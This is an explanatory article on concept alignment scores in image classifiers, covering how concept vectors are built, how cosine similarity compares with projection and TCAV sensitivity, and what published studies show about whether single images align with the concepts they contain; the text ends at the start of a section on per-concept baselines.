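# Concept alignment scores: cosine similarity between images and concept vectors

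## What does it mean for an image to point along a concept direction, and how is that scored?

A concept alignment score measures how closely a neural network's internal response to an image points along the direction that represents a human concept, such as "striped". The score is the cosine similarity between two vectors. One contains the numbers that a layer of the network outputs for the image. The other is an estimate of the direction in which those numbers shift when the concept appears in the image. When the two vectors point in roughly the same direction, researchers often take this as a sign that the image contains the concept.

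The score is appealing partly because it requires no retraining of the network and works for any concept with a few dozen example images. It was introduced in 2017 as a way to rank images. By 2024, researchers were using it to measure how strongly a concept is present in a single image, which is harder because a score can put convincing images at the top of a ranking and still be a poor guide to any single image further down.

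### Activations and directions

An image classifier is a network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs one number, called a logit, for each class, such as zebra, horse or fire engine. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The network computes the logits through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers. The numbers that one layer outputs for a picture are that picture's activations at that layer. They form a vector, and the space of all such vectors is the layer's activation space.

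These spaces have many dimensions. Inception v3, an image classifier from 2015, has a late layer whose activations form an 8 by 8 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) flatten such a grid into one long list in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper from which most of the practice derives. For this layer, the result is a vector of 131,072 numbers. More recent networks have even more activations, and Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, count over a million in the last layer of one of them.

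The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. For example, suppose we paint stripes on a plain horse in a photograph, then do the same to a sofa and a shirt in other photographs. Each edit changes the image's activations. If they move in about the same direction each time, that direction is a reasonable stand-in for "striped", and we can look for it in unedited photographs. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), a study of vision-language models (networks that take in both images and text), gives this hypothesis as the reason cosine similarity is a natural measure of alignment.

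The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is still a hypothesis. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) adopt it as a working assumption but acknowledge research on concepts that networks encode non-linearly. Other researchers have tied concepts to single neurons or to whole regions of activation space. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than a layer has neurons. If that is right, concept directions overlap slightly, and a picture with no stripes can get a small score for "striped" from the other things it shows.

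### Making a vector for "striped"

Researchers have to estimate a concept direction, usually from a probe set of images that contain the concept and images that do not. The concept does not have to be one of the network's class labels. For "striped", Kim and colleagues suggest photographs of striped objects and random photographs, and some of their experiments used as few as 30 images from a search engine. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's thesis that tested the method at length, Martin (2019) used 50 striped images from a database of textures and 50 random ones from ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used to train Inception v3.

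The original recipe then goes as follows. Run every image in the probe set through the network and record its activations z at the chosen layer. Train a linear classifier on those activations, which means finding a vector v and a single number b, the bias, such that

z · v + b > 0 for the striped images, and z · v + b < 0 for the rest.

Here z · v is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The points where z · v + b = 0 form a flat boundary through activation space, with the striped images on one side. Moving along the boundary doesn't change the classifier's output, while moving along v raises it faster than an equal step in any other direction. So v is at right angles to the boundary (its "normal") and points towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues named this vector a concept activation vector, or CAV.

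Real classifiers typically get 80 to 95% of images right, according to *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024). Accuracy on the probe set itself is almost uninformative, because with many more dimensions than images there is nearly always some flat boundary that separates the two groups. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained classifiers for 148 concepts on 50 positive and 50 negative images each. Every classifier sorted its own training images perfectly, but the average accuracy on images held back from training was 81%. When the separation is perfect and large weights aren't penalized, the training procedure can always improve its fit a little by making v longer, so the length of v grows without limit and has no meaning. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore keep only the direction, v divided by its own length.

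A simpler construction needs no classifier at all. Average the activations of the striped images, average the activations of the others, and subtract:

v = mean of z over striped images − mean of z over unstriped images.

Schmalwasser and colleagues get the same direction by subtracting the mean activation of the whole probe set from the activations of each striped image, averaging the results and scaling that average to length one. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so the vector from it to the striped mean points the same way as the difference between the group means. They also supply a bias, b = −v · m, where m is the overall mean, so that the boundary passes through m. In their measurements, this method was 46.4 times faster on average, and up to 63.6 times faster, than training the type of classifier Kim and colleagues used. Martin had recommended the difference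 of means some years earlier because results built on it varied less from run to run.

The classifier's normal and the difference of means can point in different directions. In Fisher's discriminant, a standard linear classifier, the normal is the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that records how activations vary within each group. This multiplication gives less weight to directions in which the images differ for reasons unrelated to stripes. If sofas and shirts are far apart in activation space, for example, the boundary and its normal tilt to reduce the effect of that variation. The matrix drops out, leaving the difference of means, only when the activations vary equally in all directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues state this condition and call their assumptions strong. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) distinguish filter vectors,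 which are taken from a classifier's weights, from pattern vectors, of which the difference of means is the simplest case.

### The score for one image

With a vector for "striped" in hand, take a new photograph and record its activations z at the same layer. There are two obvious ways to compare z with v. The projection is the dot product with v scaled to length one:

projection = (z · v) / ‖v‖,

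where ‖v‖ is the length of v. It measures how far z reaches in the direction of v. The cosine similarity divides by the length of z as well:

cosine = (z · v) / (‖z‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

The cosine depends only on the direction of an image's activation vector, while the projection also depends on its length. For example, if v is (1, 0) and an image has the activations (3, 4), a vector of length 5, then its projection onto v is 3 and its cosine with v is 3/5, or 0.6. Doubling the activations to (6, 8) doubles the projection to 6 but leaves the cosine at 0.6.

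In *LG-CAV*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) use the cosine between an image's activations and a concept vector, which they call the image's "activation value", because the lengths of activation vectors differ a great deal between networks. Their method needs no example pictures of the concept. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and phrases in a shared space, to compute the cosine between a picture and a phrase such as "a photo of stripes". They compute this cosine for a pool of images, then adjust a vector in another network's activation space until that network's cosines on the same images match CLIP's. They describe these values as carrying information about the extent to which a concept exists in an image, which is the strongest interpretation of the score and one that the training method depends on.

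Matching the raw cosines did not reliably produce good vectors, because the values from CLIP and the other network had very different distributions. The method had to rescale one set to fit the other, so a cosine of 0.2 in one network is not equivalent to 0.2 in another. A small cosine can also be meaningful. In a space of 131,072 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given vector typically differs from zero by only about 0.003, so a value of 0.05 would be very unlikely by chance. But a concept vector is not a random direction, so a cosine of 0.05 with a stripes vector would not show that stripes are the cause.

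The classifier that produced v labels an image by the sign of z · v + b. The cosine omits b, so a cosine of zero does not mark the classifier's boundary or, in general, any other natural dividing line between striped and unstriped pictures.

### Summing up a class

Often the question is whether a class of images, such as zebras, aligns with a concept, such as "striped". Three summary scores can help answer this. The mean cosine is the average score of all the zebra images. The positive share is the fraction of zebra images whose cosine is above zero. The gap is the mean cosine of images that contain the concept minus the mean cosine of images that do not.

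In an invented example, four zebra photographs have cosines with "striped" of 0.09, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.02, and four photographs of plain horses have 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. The zebra mean is 0.0575. The share of positive scores is 100% for both classes, so it doesn't distinguish them. Reporting only the zebra results could therefore give the false impression of strong evidence that the score detects stripes. If all eight scores were 0.1 lower, as might happen if the activations were shifted relative to the origin, both positive shares would be zero and the zebra mean would be negative, but it would still exceed the horse mean by the same 0.0225.

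So a claim that the score detects a concept needs a comparison with images that lack it. The gap between the two groups' mean scores is one such comparison, and in the example it is 0.0225 both before and after the shift. But the gap doesn't measure how spread out the scores are within each group. If every zebra and every horse scored within 0.005 of its group's mean, a gap of 0.0225 would separate the groups completely. The scores above are so scattered that the groups overlap a lot.

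The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC) takes the overlap into account. If every image scoring above some threshold is labeled striped, the true-positive rate is the share of striped images that pass the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of unstriped images that pass it. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen striped image scores higher than a randomly chosen unstriped one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means that every striped image outscores every unstriped one, 0.5 is what random guessing would give, and anything lower means that the score tends to rank the images backwards. In the example, the zebra has the higher score in 12 of the 16 zebra-horse pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.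 One of the four zebra photographs scores below three of the four horses.

Some papers already judge concept vectors by how they rank images. Nicolson and colleagues require every activation from an image with the concept to have a larger dot product with the vector than every activation from an image without it. This definition sets no threshold at zero and is equivalent to requiring an AUC of 1 from the dot product. Pahde and colleagues report the AUC of the dot product to measure how well a vector separates images. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* also makes the right kind of comparison, between images that match a concept and images that do not. The cosine distinguishes matching from mismatched pairs in early and late layers of Gemma 3 4B, a vision-language model from Google, and in all layers of InternVL, another vision-language model. This is evidence that the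 score can carry information about an image's content. However, the study's curves show means over 100 images, which don't show how often a single mismatched image outscores a matching one.

The choice of comparison images also matters. Horses are a good comparison for zebras because the two differ mainly in their stripes. Zebra pictures differ from pictures of the sky in many other ways, since they also contain legs, fur and usually grass. A "striped" vector that had picked up a little of any of these would get a high AUC against the sky even if it didn't detect stripes.

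### Sorting pictures

The practice goes back to Kim and colleagues, who used it to check that their vectors captured the intended concepts. They sorted pictures by cosine similarity to a vector and looked at the most and least similar ones. In one case, they made a "CEO" vector from ImageNet pictures and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three most similar were pinstripes, which they suggest may relate to the ties or suits a CEO might wear. In another, they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector, and the top three all showed women in neckties. They had not used any of the sorted pictures to make the vectors.

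Kim and colleagues present the sorting as qualitative confirmation, and add that it can also reveal biases in the example images used to make a concept vector. Both uses are modest, because sorting only ranks images relative to each other. Some images will always rank highest, even if none of them contains the concept, and nobody has to choose a threshold or count errors. For example, a pinstripe pattern can rank near the top for "CEO" with no chief executive in the image, because cosine similarity can reflect something that tends to go with the concept. That result is useful for finding bias, but it is a false positive if the goal is to tell whether the image contains a CEO.

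Martin repeated the exercise with zebra photographs in a late layer of Inception v3, sorting them by a vector for "banded", a texture related to "striped" but different in appearance. Martin calls the resulting order remarkably good, and the evidence is the three highest and three lowest pictures. Martin also warns that sorting is subject to confirmation bias, which is a fair worry when viewers see only six pictures and know what to expect. Cosine was one of several possible ways to sort the photographs, and Martin mentions distance from the average activations of the concept images as an alternative.

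### Sensitivity is a different question

Kim and colleagues did not build their main method on cosines between images and vectors. The method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors or TCAV, measures whether the network's output for a class would rise if one pushed the activations a little way along the concept vector. For one image and the zebra logit h, the sensitivity is

S = ∇h(z) · v,

where ∇h(z), the gradient, is the vector of rates at which the zebra logit changes as each activation changes. A positive S means that a small step towards "striped" would make the network favour "zebra" more. The TCAV score for the class is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive. In one of Martin's runs 146 of 150 zebra images had positive sensitivity to "striped".

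Because any set of images yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random negative images, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. But Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the score counts only the sign of S. When a concept has little influence, S is near zero, so tiny changes in the vector can change whether an image counts toward the score, and collecting more data does not fix this.

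The formulas for S and for the cosine are easy to confuse because both contain a dot product with v. The other vector is the image's activations in the cosine and the gradient of the class output in S. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a network encodes a concept, which they judge by the accuracy of the classifier behind the vector, from whether the network uses the concept for its predictions, which they judge by sensitivity. People use the alignment score for a third question, whether the concept is present in a given image.

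A class can be sensitive to a concept even when its images do not align with that concept. This is easiest to see at the last layer before the logits, where in many classifiers the zebra logit is a weighted sum of the activations z, h = w · z + c, with a fixed weight vector w and a constant c. The gradient of h with respect to z is then w for every image, so if w has a positive dot product with the concept vector v, every zebra image counts as sensitive and the TCAV score is 1. For example, suppose v = (1, −1), w = (3, 1) and an image has activations z = (1, 4). Then w · v = 3 − 1 = 2, so the class is sensitive to the concept, but z · v = 1 − 4 = −3, and the image's cosine similarity with the concept vector is about −0.51.

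An experiment in Martin's thesis shows the same independence in a real network. Martin took the activations of 50 horse images in a late layer of Inception v3, added larger and larger multiples of the "striped" vector, and passed the results through the remaining layers. The probability of "zebra" rose, faster for some horses than for others. It also rose for pictures of the sky, which have no stripes. The effect reflects a property of the later layers and doesn't show what the starting picture contained. The resulting class doesn't have to make sense either. Pushing far enough along the "sky" vector made the network predict "ear", one of its 1,000 classes, whatever picture Martin started from.

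Conversely, the "banded" vector sorted zebra photographs well but had a TCAV score of 0 for the zebra class. Martin reads this as a sign that the vector had learned something meaningful even though it was minimally predictive of "zebra". The vector does seem to have learned something meaningful, though the evidence is only six pictures. It is less certain that the vector was minimally predictive, because, as Schnoor and colleagues note, the score is 0 both when a concept has no influence and when its influence is always negative. In either case, one cannot infer from a TCAV score whether the images contain the concept.

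### What else goes by the name

"Concept alignment" has no standard meaning, so it helps to check which two things a paper compares. Several published measures with this name or a similar one do not compare an image with a concept vector.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) defines a Concept Alignment Score for networks that learn a separate representation for each concept and predict the class from those representations. The score clusters images by their representation of a concept and measures how uniform the true concept labels are within each cluster. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept alignment" for the similarity between the concept outputs of different images from the same class, so a model that assigned the same wrong concepts to every zebra would score perfectly. The "concept-to-class accuracy" of Huang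 and colleagues is the average cosine between concept vectors and the gradients of related classes, a graded measure related to TCAV's sensitivity. *Beyond Scalars* (2024) uses "concept alignment" for the agreement between representations in different layers of a network.

The alignment score in *ConceptScope* (2025) measures how a cosine similarity changes when one hides the part of a picture that shows a concept, or keeps only that part. For a picture from ImageNet's "freight car" class, hiding the regions for "freight train" lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and keeping only those regions raised it to 0.27. Hiding the railroad tracks or the graffiti barely changed it. Because the score compares each picture with an altered version of itself, it avoids the problem of having no natural zero.

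For Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, concept alignment is how well a vector captures the intended concept rather than something that merely accompanies it. They show that a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of this. They trained classifiers on lookalikes instead of images of the target concept, and these classifiers still identified the concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for classifiers trained normally. An image can have a high cosine with the vector from a classifier trained on lookalikes and contain only the lookalike.

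## Do images of a class align with the concepts they contain?

The most direct test would measure the cosines between photographs of zebras and a vector for "striped". It would compare these with the same photographs' cosines with concepts that zebras lack, such as "dotted", and with the "striped" cosines of animals without stripes. With enough classes and concepts, and people to label what each photograph shows, this would answer the question for one layer of one network. Published measurements of exactly this kind seem scarce. Huang and colleagues match concepts with classes, but they use class gradients instead of images, and their list of matching pairs comes from a language model that compares names.

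Several other studies come close to the direct test. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure success at different tasks. The easiest task is ranking classes, such as showing that zebras score higher for "striped" on average than horses do. Ranking single images is harder, and deciding whether one image contains the concept is hardest, because it requires a threshold chosen in advance.

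Cosine similarity can put class averages in the right order almost every time and still be close to useless for a single picture. As an invented example, suppose the cosines in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the zebra mean is 0.01 higher than the horse mean, which is half a standard deviation. Write Φ(x) for the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. The average cosine of 50 zebra pictures then exceeds that of 50 horse pictures with probability Φ(0.5 × √25) = Φ(2.5), or about 99%. A single zebra picture has a higher cosine than a single horse picture with probability Φ(0.5 / √2), or about 64%. If half the pictures are zebras, the best threshold classifies only Φ(0.5 / 2), or about 60%, of them correctly.

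### Classes ranked by their average score

In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. They run ImageNet's training images through CLIP and an image network trained without text, then fit a linear layer to convert the network's activations into CLIP's activations for the same image. CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "in a tree" into a concept vector. The score is the cosine similarity between that vector and an image's converted activations.

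When the ImageNet classes were ranked by mean cosine similarity to "in a tree", using a ResNet (a common type of image network) trained on unlabelled pictures, the top classes were ones that often appear in trees. For "red food", the American lobster ranked near the top. These results are sensible, but the evidence is a few top classes and some pictures from each, so it doesn't show how many of the 1,000 classes were ranked reasonably.

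The cosines are computed in CLIP's space, not in the network's own activation space. Moayeri and colleagues found that converting the text vectors into the network's space instead worked less well. Their results therefore show that a linear layer can extract information about the concept from the network's activations. They are weaker evidence that a cosine taken directly in the network's own space would capture the same information.

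*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), a longer paper on the approach, also runs it in reverse, generating text from the vectors that represent ImageNet classes in a network. The text described the right class in over 92% of cases across three networks. This is good evidence that the conversion preserves which class a vector represents, but the test didn't compare images with and without an attribute.

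An average score for a class can't show which images contain the concept. For example, railroad tracks are common in ImageNet's "freight car" class, according to *ConceptScope*. A high class-wide score for "railroad tracks" would accurately describe many of these images, but not those without tracks.

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) provide a broader test with human labels in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which studies post-hoc concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for each concept on a list, then predicts the class from those scores alone. The post-hoc version adds this step to an already trained network and uses concept vectors to produce the scores.

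Their network is a ResNet-18 trained on CUB, around 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species with human labels for attributes such as "white throat". For each of 112 attributes, they fit a linear classifier to the activations of the last convolutional layer, averaged over all positions in the image, and use the classifier's normal as the concept vector. The dot products of an image's activations with the 112 vectors are its concept values, and one more layer turns these into scores for the 200 species.

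One of their measures comes very close to the direct test. For every species, they average the concept values over the test images that the model classifies correctly. This gives each concept, such as "white throat", a list of 200 averages, one per species. They then compute the cosine between this list and a list of human ratings for the same species. Good agreement would give a value near 1. The values varied widely, which they take as a sign that the model's concepts often don't match what people see.

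This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The human ratings run from 0 to 1, while the concept values leave out the classifier's bias and can all be negative. Suppose two species have ratings of 1 and 0 for "white throat" and average concept values of −0.3 and −0.5. The white-throated species has the higher average, as it should, but the cosine between the two lists is about −0.51. Their correlation, which subtracts each list's mean first, is 1.

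Aysel and colleagues also compare the ratings with the weights in the model's last layer, and get a cosine similarity of −0.63 for "black eye colour". This result concerns how the model uses the concept. The model's predictions don't determine the value, because adding the same constant to that concept's weights for all 200 species would change the cosine without changing any prediction.

### When every class gets the same concept

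*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) compares concept scores with the concepts that belong to a class. Its first test uses five animals from ImageNet: cheetah, garter snake, tiger, mud turtle and zebra. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, produces example pictures from descriptions such as "white animal with black stripes". The method then finds the example pictures whose ResNet50 activations are nearest to those of a test image. A concept's relevance is the share of these neighbours that are examples of it.

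Each image gets a list of relevance scores. Chiaburu and colleagues compute the cosine between this list and a list of correct answers, which has a 1 for each concept that belongs to the class and a 0 for the others. Because this cosine compares two lists of concept scores, it measures accuracy and is not an alignment score.

CoProNN averaged between 0.92 and 0.996 on the five animals. Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), an older method, did about as well, with 0.95 to 1.0. IBD is closer to the alignment score. It splits the weight vector of a class into parts that lie along concept vectors, then takes the dot product of each part with the image's activations. TCAV, which measures sensitivity, got only 0.07 for zebras, and its best result was 0.51, for snakes. A method that gave all five concepts the same score would get 1/√5, or about 0.45.

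The high figures for CoProNN and IBD are less impressive than they seem, because each description fits exactly one of the five animals. A network that recognised zebras could match them with "white animal with black stripes" even if it had no separate representation of stripes.

Chiaburu and colleagues repeated the test with ready-made pictures of "striped", "dotted" and "chequered" things from Broden, a collection of labelled concept images. CoProNN still scored 0.998 for zebras and 0.997 for tigers, but only 0.12 for cheetahs, because "striped" came out as the dominant concept for all five animals. A test on zebras and tigers alone would have missed this problem. The "striped" pictures showed patches of animals, while the "dotted" and "chequered" ones showed clothing, materials or computer drawings, so the method may well have matched animals with animals.

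Another test used five species of wild bee that share concepts. Two of the species have two of the three concepts. CoProNN averaged 0.78 and 0.76 on these, and the other two methods did worse. Giving all three concepts the same score would yield 2/√6, or about 0.82, so all three methods did worse than scores that carry no information. CoProNN tended to give one of the two concepts a high score and miss the other.

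### Images ranked by their own score

Sorting images within one class is a better check than sorting classes, because a vector that only detected the class could not order its images meaningfully. Moayeri and colleagues sorted images of American lobsters by their similarity to "red food", and the least similar ones showed uncooked lobsters. The same network and vector therefore captured a difference between lobsters. Moayeri and colleagues show only the two ends of the order, as they do for the class rankings.

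Moayeri and colleagues also provide numbers, which makes theirs the best of these studies on ranking images. They used RIVAL10, a set of images with human labels for 28 attributes. They converted a ResNet-50's activations into CLIP's space and predicted whether each image had an attribute from its similarity to the attribute's text vector. The AUC was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75.

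An AUC of 0.8 is clearly better than chance, though in about one pair in five the image without the attribute gets the higher score. Part of that score may come from recognising classes rather than attributes. The two are closely tied in RIVAL10, where a linear classifier given only the true attribute labels predicts the right class 94.5% of the time. If nearly all the birds have visible wings and few other things do, a vector that responds to birds will rank images well for "wings". Computing the AUC separately within each class would show how much of the 0.8 comes from the attributes themselves.

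The same similarities can also compare whole datasets. ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes, has significantly higher similarities to "indoors" overall than ImageNet. Such comparisons can show that new data differ from the training data, and they work even when the similarities for single photographs are very inaccurate, because the errors average out.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, using a method called EZPC. EZPC starts with CLIP's text vectors for thousands of phrases written by the language model GPT-3, such as "large wings". It then adjusts these vectors in training so that an image's scores on all the concepts, combined with the class names' scores, reproduce CLIP's predictions. EZPC scales both the image's vector and the concept vectors to length one, so an image's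 score on a concept is a cosine.

They retrieved the nine highest-scoring images for several concepts. "Large wings" brought up birds, "large buildings" brought up architecture, and "a red background" brought up pictures with a lot of red. The sets are coherent, and they conclude that the concept vectors capture "visually grounded semantics". But a vector for "bird" would also have brought up birds. Training also changes the vectors a good deal. On ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, the cosine similarity between a trained vector and its initial text vector averages 0.65.

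### Picking out the concepts in one image

To explain a prediction, people often rank the concepts for an image by their scores and show the top few. This compares scores from different concept vectors, so it works only if a given score means about the same thing for every concept.

In the simplest version, the concepts are classes and exactly one of them is right. Moayeri and colleagues sorted ImageNet pictures into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, by choosing the category whose text vector had the highest cosine with the picture's converted activations. Networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures got 85% right, while guessing would get about 6% if the categories were equally common. This is strong evidence that cosines carry information about what single images show. But concepts such as stripes and dots don't have to have exactly one right answer. A picture may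 contain either, both or neither, and the highest of several cosines doesn't reveal which.

Aysel and colleagues test the harder version on CUB. For each image, they rank the 112 concepts and check how many of the top ones appear among the image's human labels. They rank the concepts in three ways: by the concept value, by the weight linking the concept to the predicted species, and by the product of the two, which is the concept's contribution to that species' score.

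| Concepts ranked by | Top concept present, all test images | Top five present, all test images | Top concept present, correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept value | 84.3% | 77.2% | 85.4% |
| Weight for the predicted species | 39.2% | 37.1% | 48.5% |
| Value times weight | 49.3% | 41.2% | 55.4% |

Aysel and colleagues emphasise the last row. A prediction depends on the products, so a user who asks why the model chose a species gets the concepts with the largest products. About half the time, the top concept isn't in the picture. For an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat", and "black throat" came fourth. For a brown pelican, the top five concepts included a bill shorter than the head, and none of the five was present.

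These problems are serious for the explanations but tell us less about alignment scores, because a large product doesn't mean that the concept is present. Suppose the weight linking "yellow nape" to the brown pelican is −2 and the image's value for "yellow nape" is −3. The product is 6, so the concept ranks as important, but the absence of a yellow nape is what supports the prediction. A list of important concepts can therefore include an absent one for a good reason, though a user who reads "yellow nape" is unlikely to guess that the concept is absent.

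Only the first row bears on alignment scores. All 112 values for an image come from the same activation vector, so if the concept vectors have equal lengths, ranking by dot product gives the same order as ranking by cosine. In that case, a concept picked by cosine is present in the image about five times out of six. This is the best result in these studies for attributes in single images rather than whole categories.

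Some attributes, such as black eyes, are common among birds, so naming the most common attribute for every picture would often be right. The 84.3% would be more informative next to the score of that strategy. It also covers only the highest of 112 values. The share falls to 77.2% for the top five, and neither figure provides a threshold for separating present concepts from absent ones.

In EZPC, Ozdemir and colleagues count a concept as active when the product of its score for the image and its score for the predicted class name exceeds 0.01. The average ImageNet-100 image has 490 active concepts out of 4,751, more than any photograph shows. They don't see this as a problem because their explanations use only the top-ranked concepts. One likely reason for the high number is that the trained concept vectors are very similar. The mean cosine similarity between two different vectors is 0.75,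 so an image that aligns with one will tend to align with most of the others.

The top of the ranking has errors too. The supplement to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* lists the ten strongest concepts for several images. For a picture of a train, "a bus lane" comes first at 0.030, ahead of "rail vehicle" at 0.025, and "lots of fire hoses" is also on the list. For a tiger shark, "a shark cage" ranks above "a shark". Ozdemir and colleagues acknowledge that some top concepts reflect the class rather than the picture, such as "a hammock" for an image of the sea. This is expected, because the class name's own score is part of the product. Averaging over nine images doesn't remove the errors either. The top concepts for the cardinal, a red bird, include "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs.

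### CLIP's scores against human labels

The studies above convert activations or train new vectors. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) checks CLIP's own scores, which compare its vector for an image with its vector for a phrase. It uses expert-defined concepts and three collections with human labels: CUB, RIVAL (the source of the attributes in the ranking test above) and AwA2, which contains animal pictures. For each collection, it reports the accuracy of the concept scores and of a linear classifier that predicts the class from them.

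| Collection | Number of concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 312 | 24.4% | 75.8% |
| RIVAL | 18 | 58.9% | 95.6% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 49.0% | 90.1% |

Class accuracy is high everywhere, but concept accuracy is far lower. The classifier can predict the right class from wrong concept scores, as long as the scores differ reliably between classes. For example, if pictures of a certain red bird always get a high score for "red eye", the classifier can use that score to identify the species even if the bird's eyes are black.

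Vemuri and colleagues measure consistency within a class, which is no better a guide because a model that makes the same mistakes throughout a class also counts as consistent. On their measure, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.86 on CUB and 0.98 on AwA2.

In the errors that Selvaraj and colleagues show on CUB, CLIP tends to assign the bird's main colour to every part of its body. For one red bird, the eight highest-scoring concepts range from "a red coloured breast" (0.294) to a "rufous" (reddish-brown) under tail (0.282), and they include a red eye and a red wing. CLIP seems to detect both the colour red and a bird, but it doesn't reliably match the colour to the right part. The top eight scores are within 0.012 of each other, so a small error can change their order.

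For a chimpanzee image from AwA2, the highest-scoring concepts were "hooves" at 0.013 and "tusks" at 0.012. These scores look like shares that add up to one across the 85 concepts. If so, an even split would give each concept 0.0118, and CLIP's scores would barely distinguish between the concepts.

Selvaraj and colleagues give no formula for concept accuracy, so it is unclear how accurate guessing would be. CUB's 312 attributes include many alternative colours for the same body part, so most of them are absent from any given bird, and answering "absent" every time would get most labels right. Their figure of 24.4% must therefore reflect a stricter measure or a badly placed threshold. Either way, it isn't directly comparable with the 84.3% that Aysel and colleagues report for the top-ranked concept.

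The same caution applies to the RIVAL results, where Moayeri and colleagues found an AUC of 0.8 and Selvaraj and colleagues found an accuracy of 58.9%. The studies use different networks and different numbers of attributes. Even for a single network, both figures could be right, because accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold.

Selvaraj and colleagues then added a linear layer to CLIP and trained it with a few human concept labels (nine per class for CUB). Concept accuracy rose to 63.5% on CUB, 77.5% on RIVAL and 81.1% on AwA2. In a separate test on images of white blood cells, which used a version of CLIP made for pathology and half of the available labels, accuracy on 31 cell attributes rose from 42.6% to 64.2%. So the network's activations contained much information about the concepts that cosine similarity with a text vector did not capture.

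Later results from EZPC (Ozdemir et al.) also show that accurate class predictions don't guarantee relevant concepts. EZPC's training can put more weight on reproducing CLIP's predictions and less on keeping the concept vectors close to their original text. Raising that weight from 1 to 100 slightly improved the paper's combined accuracy measure on ImageNet-100, from 0.682 to 0.692, but it also brought unrelated concepts into the top of the list in the paper's examples.

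### Where in the picture the score comes from

If an image scores high for "white throat" because it shows a white throat, the region around the throat should contribute most to the score. Aysel and colleagues test this by computing the dot product with the concept vector at each position in the image, before the averaging step. They mark the positions with the highest values and check whether the marked region contains the centre of the relevant body part. 89 of the 112 concepts belong to a particular part.

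When the region covered one twelfth of the image, it contained the right point 14.9% of the time for the concept with the highest value, compared with 8.3% for a region of that size placed at random. When it covered half the image, it contained the right point 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random placement. The map for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the whole bird, and a map for "blue crown" was strongest near the leg.

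The attribute chosen using the concept values was present 84.3% of the time, but the same values located it hardly better than chance. One explanation is that the vectors respond to the bird as a whole. If the activations indicate roughly which species it is, they also indicate what colour its throat probably is, so the score will be right for most birds and wrong for an unusual one. The test can't prove this, because each position in a late layer draws on a large part of the picture, and the strongest response to a throat may not be exactly on the throat.

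Ozdemir and colleagues report a much better result for location. They divided each photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird from CUB, into 49 patches and scored every patch for "a blue-gray body", which they chose as a concept that fits the bird, and "a red face", which doesn't. The highest-scoring patch fell on the bird in 96.7% of the images for "a blue-gray body" and in 1.7% for "a red face". The share of the picture's total score that fell on the bird was 50.7% for "a blue-gray body" and 3.1% for "a red face".

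This has the structure of the direct test, since it compares a concept that belongs to the class with one that does not, on the same images. The contrast is very large, but the test covers only one species and one hand-picked pair of concepts. It is also easier than the test by Aysel and colleagues, because a patch anywhere on the bird counts, so a vector that detected birds in general would do well.

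The near-zero result for "a red face" is open to a similar doubt. Before drawing the map, EZPC subtracts each patch's average score over all concepts and sets negative results to zero. A concept that scores below average on every kind of picture would therefore produce an empty map for every species. Testing "a red face" on images of a species that has one would show whether this happened.

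## How can a concept be present and the cosine still be low?

A concept that scores low on every kind of picture may have a vector that points the wrong way. But the cosine can also be low when the vector is exactly right.

Suppose v has length one and points precisely in the direction in which activations move when someone adds stripes to a picture. Let m be the mean activation vector over a large collection of images. Any one image's activations z are then m plus a deviation, z − m, so

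cos(z, v) = (m · v + (z − m) · v) / ‖z‖.

The term (z − m) · v measures how much this image differs from the average in the "striped" direction. The term m · v is the same for every image, and the length ‖z‖ depends on everything in the picture. A negative m · v or a large ‖z‖ can make the cosine low even for an image full of stripes.

### Every concept has its own baseline

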